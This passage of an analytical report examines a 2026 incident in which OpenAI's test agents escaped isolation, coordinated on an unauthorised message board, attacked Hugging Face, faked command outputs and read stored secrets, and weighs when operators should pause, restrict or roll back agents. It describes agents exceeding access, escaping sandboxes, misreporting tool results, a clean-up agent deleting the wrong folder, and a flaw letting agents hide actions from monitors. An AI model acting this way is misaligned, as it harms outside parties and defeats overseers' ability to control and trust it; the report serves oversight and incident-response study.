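METR also found that, of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined the attack, most of them quickly. Some recognised that it was wrong and refused. If one agent misbehaves on a shared channel, responders should therefore treat it as a warning about every agent that can read the channel.

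The two accounts seem to conflict over whether agents altered the records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had faked a command's output. The transcripts and the monitors' logs may be different records, which would reconcile the two statements. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them remained visible. Still, they show that a monitor can't always assume that tool results are genuine.

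The investigators couldn't check OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were out of scope. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, though they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, to analyse most of the material. They warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

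Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. They said this in July or August, so it isn't clear how many of them knew at the time.

Press coverage focused on the missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" them. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* claims more than OpenAI did, which spoke only of an earlier response. The article also points out a gap in European law. Developers of the most powerful AI models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but this duty begins when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never released the main model in this case. Regulators might therefore not be told about incidents during the stage when companies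 run their least restricted tests.

### Hindsight and the acceptance of repeated deviations

OpenAI accepts more blame in its shorter account than in its technical report. The technical report says that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the shorter account says that they "should" have. The "could" claim is hard to dispute, but the "should" claim is a judgement about what people ought to have done with the information they had, and hindsight bias makes such judgements unreliable.

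Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. In the best-known experiment, described in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People rated an outcome as more likely if they had been told it occurred, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

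The timeline above could lead readers to make the same mistake, because it includes only the signals that turned out to matter. The on-call staff in June may have dealt with dozens of strange but harmless alerts from hacking tests that month. OpenAI doesn't report how many. The decision to continue looks more reasonable if 200 similar alerts had proved harmless than if only two had.

Even so, hindsight doesn't explain everything. OpenAI had decided beforehand that the agents should not communicate or reach the internet freely, so both behaviors violated its own design when staff observed them. The responders in June also understood the main facts, and they didn't need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to know that the isolation had failed. A fair test of the decision would be to give responders at other companies the June evidence, mixed with ordinary alerts and without telling them the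 outcome, and count how many would stop the evaluation.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a different explanation of such decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had damaged seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Engineers examined the damage each time, found reasons to consider it acceptable and approved the next launch. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, until a seal failed completely. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She argued that the people involved mostly followed the rules and believed they were acting responsibly.

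Parts of the OpenAI case fit this description. Staff saw agents break out of their limits in May and again in June, and nothing terrible followed either time. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a common problem that it works on constantly. When agents often cheat, staff may not see another violation as an emergency.

But Vaughan's account requires people to know about the earlier deviations and come to accept them. The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know the message board existed, so they could not have accepted it. Vaughan's idea of "structural secrecy" fits this better. It describes how dividing an organisation into teams and levels keeps information from those who need it, without anyone trying to hide it. Choosing one explanation for the whole case would be overconfident. Acceptance may explain the decision in June, and missing information explains at least part of the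 decision to restart in July.

To avoid gradually accepting warning signs, a company can write down in advance which events require a stop, so that a harmless outcome doesn't change the rule. To keep responders from missing information, it needs a shared record that they must search before closing an incident or restarting a run. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. A log entry from May under "agents communicating without permission" would have given the July responders a reason to look beyond the broken store.

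Tolerating a deviation can also be riskier with AI models than with rocket seals. Damage to a seal on one flight didn't make the next seal more likely to fail, but OpenAI's agents kept training while they had the message board and internet access, and were sometimes rewarded for getting around their limits. Each week of delay therefore gave the model more practice at the behaviour staff had observed, and rebuilding the package store could not undo that training.

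In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Axios reports, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The timing suggests that at least some companies look for such incidents only after another company has found one.

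## When slowing down or stopping is justified

OpenAI's responders let the June evaluation continue, but they could have intervened without ending it. They could have slowed the agents down, cut off their access to the package store, or paused them while somebody read the message board. Such options matter because most alarms are false, and an operator whose only real response is to shut down the agent will probably ignore many alarms.

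### Seven ways to respond

| Response | Main cost | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Record more | Storage, and time to read the records | All the agent's work, plus evidence for a later decision |
| Slow the rate of action | A later finish | All the work, and time for someone to step in |
| Ask a person | Somebody's attention, and a wait for the answer | All the work, and the choice about the next action |
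| Work read-only | No changes until someone restores access | The agent's ability to investigate |
| Pause | All progress stops, and deadlines may pass | The agent's context and the state of its environment |
| Roll back | The work done since the saved state | The work done before it |
| End the run | The agent's context and any unfinished work | Results already saved elsewhere |

Recording more doesn't prevent harm by itself, so it suits weak signs like the first retries in the storage clean-up. Slowing the agent down gives people time to respond. The clean-up agent took six steps over 12 minutes between using the administrator's key and deleting the folder. If the harness had allowed only one step every ten minutes after the agent used the key, the deletion would have come an hour later.

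Read-only access would have prevented the deletion and still let the agent look for the missing folder. But it's a poor safeguard against harm caused by reading, as when OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets.

Pausing an agent should include suspending its access, because scripts and helper agents it started may keep running. When OpenAI took its damaged package store offline on 5 July, it also revoked the agents' credentials and preserved the store's contents for investigators.

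An operator can start with a strong response and relax it later. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company first paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided separately for each kind of work whether it could resume.

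### When a pause is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the agent will cause harm if it continues, L the loss if it does, r the share of that loss that a pause would avert, and C the cost of pausing. Continuing has an expected cost of pL. Pausing costs C, plus the part of the expected loss that it fails to avert. The operator should therefore pause when

pL > C + p(1 − r)L

which simplifies to

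p × r × L > C

Dividing by rL gives the lowest chance of harm that justifies a pause. Suppose a pause costs $150 in an engineer's time and delayed work, and averts 80% of the loss:

| Possible harm | Loss | Pause if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, such as deleting live customer data | $200,000 | 150 / (0.8 × 200,000) = 0.09% |
| Reversible, such as moving files to the wrong folder | $500 | 150 / (0.8 × 500) = 37.5% |

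Here p is the chance of harm once the alarm has gone off. In the earlier example of a company with 100,000 runs, 1 alarm in 96 was real, so p was about 1%. Pausing on 96 such alarms costs $14,400. The pauses avert $160,000 on average if the possible loss is $200,000 each time, but only $400 if it is $500. Pausing can therefore be justified before irreversible actions even when the monitor has very low precision, but not before reversible ones where the possible loss is small.

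The value of r depends on what happens during the pause. It is zero if the alarm comes after the harm, and low if a reviewer just tells the agent to carry on. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If r were 0.136, the threshold for the $200,000 loss would rise from 0.09% to 0.55%.

The same reasoning helps an operator choose between two responses. A stronger response is worth its extra cost when

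p × (r₂ − r₁) × L > C₂ − C₁

where 1 marks the milder response and 2 the stronger one. Suppose that read-only access costs $40 and averts 70% of a $200,000 loss, while a pause costs $150 and averts 80%. Read-only access is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.03%, but a full pause is better only above 0.55%. Between those values, letting the agent continue without the power to change anything is the best of the three choices.

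### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows p exactly, but for a single decision the average of the plausible values is enough. If an engineer thinks p is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the average is 0.505%. That is high enough to justify a pause to prevent the $200,000 loss, even though the true value may be far below the threshold.

Getting a reliable average is much harder. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.09%, an operator would need about 3,200 comparable alarms that all proved harmless. Few companies will have such a record, particularly for a new model, so a lack of harm so far is rarely a good enough reason to continue towards an irreversible action.

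The loss may be even harder to estimate because a few cases can account for most of the average. Suppose 99% of harmful runs cost $2,000 and 1% cost $20 million, so the average loss is about $202,000. An operator who used the typical loss of $2,000 would pause only when p exceeded 9.4%, roughly a hundred times the correct threshold.

Some losses, such as the exposure of a patient's medical history, have no agreed monetary value, and others have no clear upper limit. Putting an invented number into the formula would make the answer look more precise than it is. A fixed rule avoids this false precision, such as requiring a named person's approval before any agent sends medical records outside the hospital. Losses can also fall on outsiders. Hugging Face bore much of the damage from OpenAI's evaluation, so an operator that counted only its own losses would have set L too low.

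The formula also treats r as fixed, although much of the benefit of a pause comes from what people learn during it. Suppose the clean-up agent is about to delete a folder. This would save $1,000 in storage, but there is a 0.3% chance that the folder holds live data worth $200,000.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete now | 1,000 − 0.003 × 200,000 = $400 |
| Never delete | $0 |
| Spend $150 to find out, then decide | 0.997 × 1,000 − 150 = $847 |

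If the only choices were deleting and cancelling, deleting would be better. Checking first is better than either, because the engineer can still delete the folder if the check shows that doing so is safe. The operator can end a pause at any time but can't reverse the deletion. Economists call the benefit of keeping both choices open the option value of waiting. Waiting has no such value if the result of the check wouldn't change the decision, or if nobody uses the time to investigate.

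What people learn from one run may also help with others. After OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, it used the failures to build new tests. The formula for a single run omits this benefit.

### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

Partnership on AI proposes three factors for deciding how robust an agent's failure detection should be: the stakes of its actions, how reversible they are, and what the agent's design enables it to do (its affordances). The proposal is about monitoring, but its factors correspond well to the quantities in the rule for pausing.

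| Factor | Examples that call for stronger controls | Examples that call for weaker ones | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive data; work that affects health or creates legal liability | Scheduling; summarising | Higher stakes raise L |
| Reversibility | Payments; deletions; sent messages | Work in a test environment | Irreversible actions raise L and make a late pause useless |
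| Affordances | Choosing and chaining tools freely; memory that lasts between sessions | Predefined tools and workflows | Wider affordances raise p and make it harder to estimate |

The factors multiply, so a high value on one of them doesn't always justify a pause. A meeting invitation sent to the wrong colleague is irreversible, but it causes only brief embarrassment. Partnership on AI's framework gives no weights or thresholds, so an operator who only counted the high-risk factors could rate that invitation as risky as a payment.

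Reversibility also changes with time. Partnership on AI classifies actions through outside services as conditionally reversible. For example, a hotel may let an agent cancel a booking until 6 p.m. and charge the full price afterwards. An alarm at 5:50 p.m. should get a faster response than one at noon.

Operators can often change this factor. If the harness moved files to a recycle bin and kept them for 30 days, a wrong deletion might cost $500 instead of $200,000. With the figures above, the operator would then pause only when p exceeded 37.5%, instead of 0.09%. Making actions reversible may reduce interruptions more than improving the monitor would, though it won't help with leaked data, because a leak can't be undone.

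### Who has to prove what

Investigators often can't tell quickly whether an alarm is real, so an operator needs a rule for alarms that stay unresolved. In August 2026, OpenAI chose a rule that favours pausing. Its monitors read the model's reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

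Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the required pause as immediate. Under OpenAI's own wording, people carry out the pause and may also end the experiment sooner. The company was still working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page. Even if OpenAI met both time limits, notification and investigation could together take an hour.

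The rule would have helped on 19 July if that day's security alert had counted as severe, because the agents didn't read the 956 secrets until 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. It would have been too slow for the storage clean-up, where the deletion came only 12 minutes after the clear alarm. When the lead time is that short, the harness has to suspend the agent first and let people investigate afterwards.

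The opposite default is to continue unless someone shows that the alarm is real. To compare the two defaults, suppose a company receives 100 severe alarms, of which 5 are real. Within half an hour, its staff clear 60 false alarms and confirm 3 real ones. That leaves 37 unresolved alarms, 2 of them real.

| Default for unresolved alarms | Unnecessary pauses | Real problems that continue |
|---|---|---|
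| Pause | 35 | 0 |
| Continue | 0 | 2 |

Pausing is the better default here if 2 × r × L > 37 × C. With r at 0.8, the loss has to be more than about 23 times the cost of a pause. An intrusion into another company's systems probably meets that condition, but a badly formatted report doesn't. This supports OpenAI's decision to reserve the rule for severe alerts.

The default also affects how hard people look for an answer. If work stops until someone clears the alarm, the team that wants to continue has a strong reason to investigate, but also a reason to call the alarm false too soon. OpenAI doesn't define "conclusively", and finding the cause of an alarm doesn't make it false. In June, the responders correctly traced the scanning to a hacking test, but the agents really had broken out of their isolation. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause work and who may approve restarting it. Having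 someone outside the affected team approve restarts would reduce the pressure to dismiss alarms early.

The same question arises for whole models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI must therefore justify continuing to develop such a model.

In August 2026, Anthropic took a different position, saying that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies make further work depend on safeguards, though Axios presents their positions as a divergence. They differ over whether their existing safeguards are good enough, and a company that wants to continue isn't a neutral judge of that.

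### When an agent should ask

An agent can apply the cost rule itself by asking a person when p × r × L exceeds the cost of the question. But it would have to rely on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. The clean-up agent was convinced it had found the right folder, so it would have put p close to zero. The agents tested in *AgentAbstain* also weren't noticeably more cautious about actions that would change something.

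Rules based on observable events avoid some of this problem. An operator could require a question before any irreversible action if

- the target isn't the one the user named,
- a result has contradicted a written expectation, or
- the agent needs access that nobody granted for this task.

The clean-up agent met the first condition at 10:00, when it substituted another team's folder for the missing one. A useful question would have been: "The exports folder isn't in the project. Another team has a folder with the same name. Is that the one to delete?" The engineer could have answered this in seconds. If the agent had only asked "May I continue?", the engineer would not have learned about the substitution.

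The formula justifies a $5 question that averts 60% of a $200,000 loss whenever p exceeds 0.004%, which could mean asking before almost every deletion. But frequent questions make people less attentive, and a decline in attention as steep as the one in Anthropic's study would more than triple the threshold. It would be better for the agent to ask once, listing all the folders it intends to delete. It can continue with undisputed folders while it waits, which lowers the cost of asking, but it shouldn't treat silence as consent to an irreversible action.

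The harness also needs a separate check, because an agent that would bypass a security control may ignore a rule to ask first. According to OpenAI, auto-review in Codex either prompts the user to confirm a risky action or blocks it. This works even if the agent doesn't detect its own mistake, as long as the reviewing model does.

### Rolling back a failed run

A pause leaves the agent's false conclusion in its context. Rollback can remove it if the saved state is from before the mistake. The clean-up agent wrote its false note at step 48 and used the administrator's key at step 60. If the harness returned it to step 59, its context would still contain the false conclusion that it had found the right folder.

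Dubey tested whether rollback repairs failed runs. The agent had to gather facts with tools and report a total, and deterministic checks flagged the runs that went wrong. Dubey returned each of 55 incorrect runs to its last fact-gathering step and let the model continue with different instructions. An evaluator graded the new attempts against the correct answers, which the agent never saw. The reported percentages are averages over three repeats.

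| What the agent received after rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, just another attempt | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| An instruction to check again | 36% |
| The failed check and the values it found | 36% |
| The name of the failed check, without values | 45% |

Another attempt sometimes succeeds by luck, so the right comparison is the 16% recovery rate for retries that didn't name the failed check. Naming it recovered almost three times as many runs and took fewer model calls per recovery (6.4 compared with 14.7). Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised task success from 52% to 73%. The checks hadn't flagged any correct runs, so the retries broke none.

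Only the 45% result remained statistically significant after Dubey corrected for testing several instructions. The experiment suggests that the agent didn't need to be given the answer, since the message with values contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 runs but led to no more recoveries than the message without them. It doesn't establish that naming the check works better than supplying the values, because Dubey compared each instruction only with plain retrying.

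In a smaller live test, Dubey planted five kinds of fault, each in five runs, and let the system attempt a repair after every behavioural alarm. The repairs worked only for goal drift, where four of five runs recovered. When a tool was broken, retrying fetched the same broken result, so the system escalated the run instead. It also escalated loops without repairing them, but it ended each one after 10 steps instead of 30, which saved computing. Fabricated figures never set off the behavioural alarm and needed a separate check. A wrong but plausible figure from a tool also passes the checks, so it would not trigger a rollback.

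These results come from tasks whose effects were easy to undo. Rebuilding a conversation doesn't restore a deleted folder or recall an email. For real systems, the harness must save the environment along with the conversation, including any notes in the agent's long-term memory. Otherwise, it may return the agent to step 47 while the environment is still as it was at step 66. If an action can't be undone, the operator may be able to compensate for it with, for example, a refund or a correction.

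### Objections to pausing

Pausing an agent can leave a system half changed. Suppose the agent is moving customer records between databases and has deleted a batch from the old one but not yet written it to the new one. Pausing at that point could lose the batch. The harness can reduce this risk by grouping dependent changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all, and by pausing only between transactions.

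Sometimes waiting for a safe point is too dangerous. If stopping now would cost $5,000 in repairs and stopping in two minutes would cost $150, then with the earlier loss of $200,000 and r of 0.8, stopping now saves money only when the chance of harm *within those two minutes* exceeds about 3%. An agent copying records should usually finish the batch, but it should stop partway through if it is sending those records to a stranger.

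Deadlines raise C. If an agent has to file a tax return by midnight and lateness brings a $10,000 fine, the threshold for pausing to prevent a $200,000 loss rises from 0.09% to about 6.3%. Pausing may also cause harm when the agent's job is to prevent it, such as by closing a security hole during an attack. The operator then needs a person or a simpler program ready to take over. But a deadline doesn't reduce the loss from a wrong action, and questions asked early in the run are much less likely to make the filing late than questions asked at 11:50 p.m.

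The objection that people may disable the monitor is harder to answer. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm users and operators. The maintainers of security rules added far more exclusions than they withdrew. If each unnecessary pause had an independent 1% chance of leading someone to switch the monitor off, there would be a 62% chance that it was off after 95 such pauses.

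An operator can include this effect in the cost of pausing:

C_total = C + d × V

where d is the chance that an unnecessary pause leads someone to disable the monitor, and V is the value of the protection that the company would lose. If d is 1% and V is $100,000, each unnecessary pause costs $1,150 instead of $150. For a $200,000 loss, the threshold rises from 0.09% to about 0.7%. Nobody has measured d for agent monitors, so these figures only illustrate how much it could matter.

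False alarms are a good reason to respond to weak alarms by recording more or restricting the agent to read-only access, and to save pauses for actions that nobody can undo. Operators should still act on a clear alarm, even if earlier ones were false. A company could also require a second person's approval to disable the monitor, so that one tired engineer can't remove everyone's protection.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

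A company with thousands of agents may have to decide whether to pause all of them at once. If 1,000 agents each had an independent 0.01% chance of escaping their test environment, there would be about a 9.5% chance that at least one would escape. Agents that share a model and a network aren't independent, since a weakness that lets one escape may let many escape. Pausing only the agent that set off the alarm would then leave most of the risk, but pausing all of them would stop a lot of useful work.

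After the July intrusion, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

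In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. These allowed agents to escape their isolation, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents on separate tasks. One flaw, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could let attackers run their own code on affected systems, so the tests also protected people who had no connection with OpenAI's agents.

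The discoveries don't prove that the pause was worthwhile. OpenAI could have run the same tests while training continued, so the discoveries were not entirely due to the pause. The pause did add protection during the search, while the flaws were still unfixed. If it cost $100 million and averted 80% of the expected loss from continuing, it was worthwhile only if that expected loss exceeded $125 million. OpenAI has published neither the cost of the pause nor the expected loss.

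OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and evaluation, so the models resumed work with less access than before. This is a sensible middle course, because an agent without internet access can still be useful and has fewer ways to harm outsiders. But the earlier escapes went through internal services, so cutting the direct internet connection isn't enough unless those services are secure too.

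The evidence for resuming came mainly from OpenAI itself. The Tribune reports that the company found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. Agents might still get online by routes that are difficult to exploit or that monitors would notice, and in the second case safety depends on how quickly staff respond. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.
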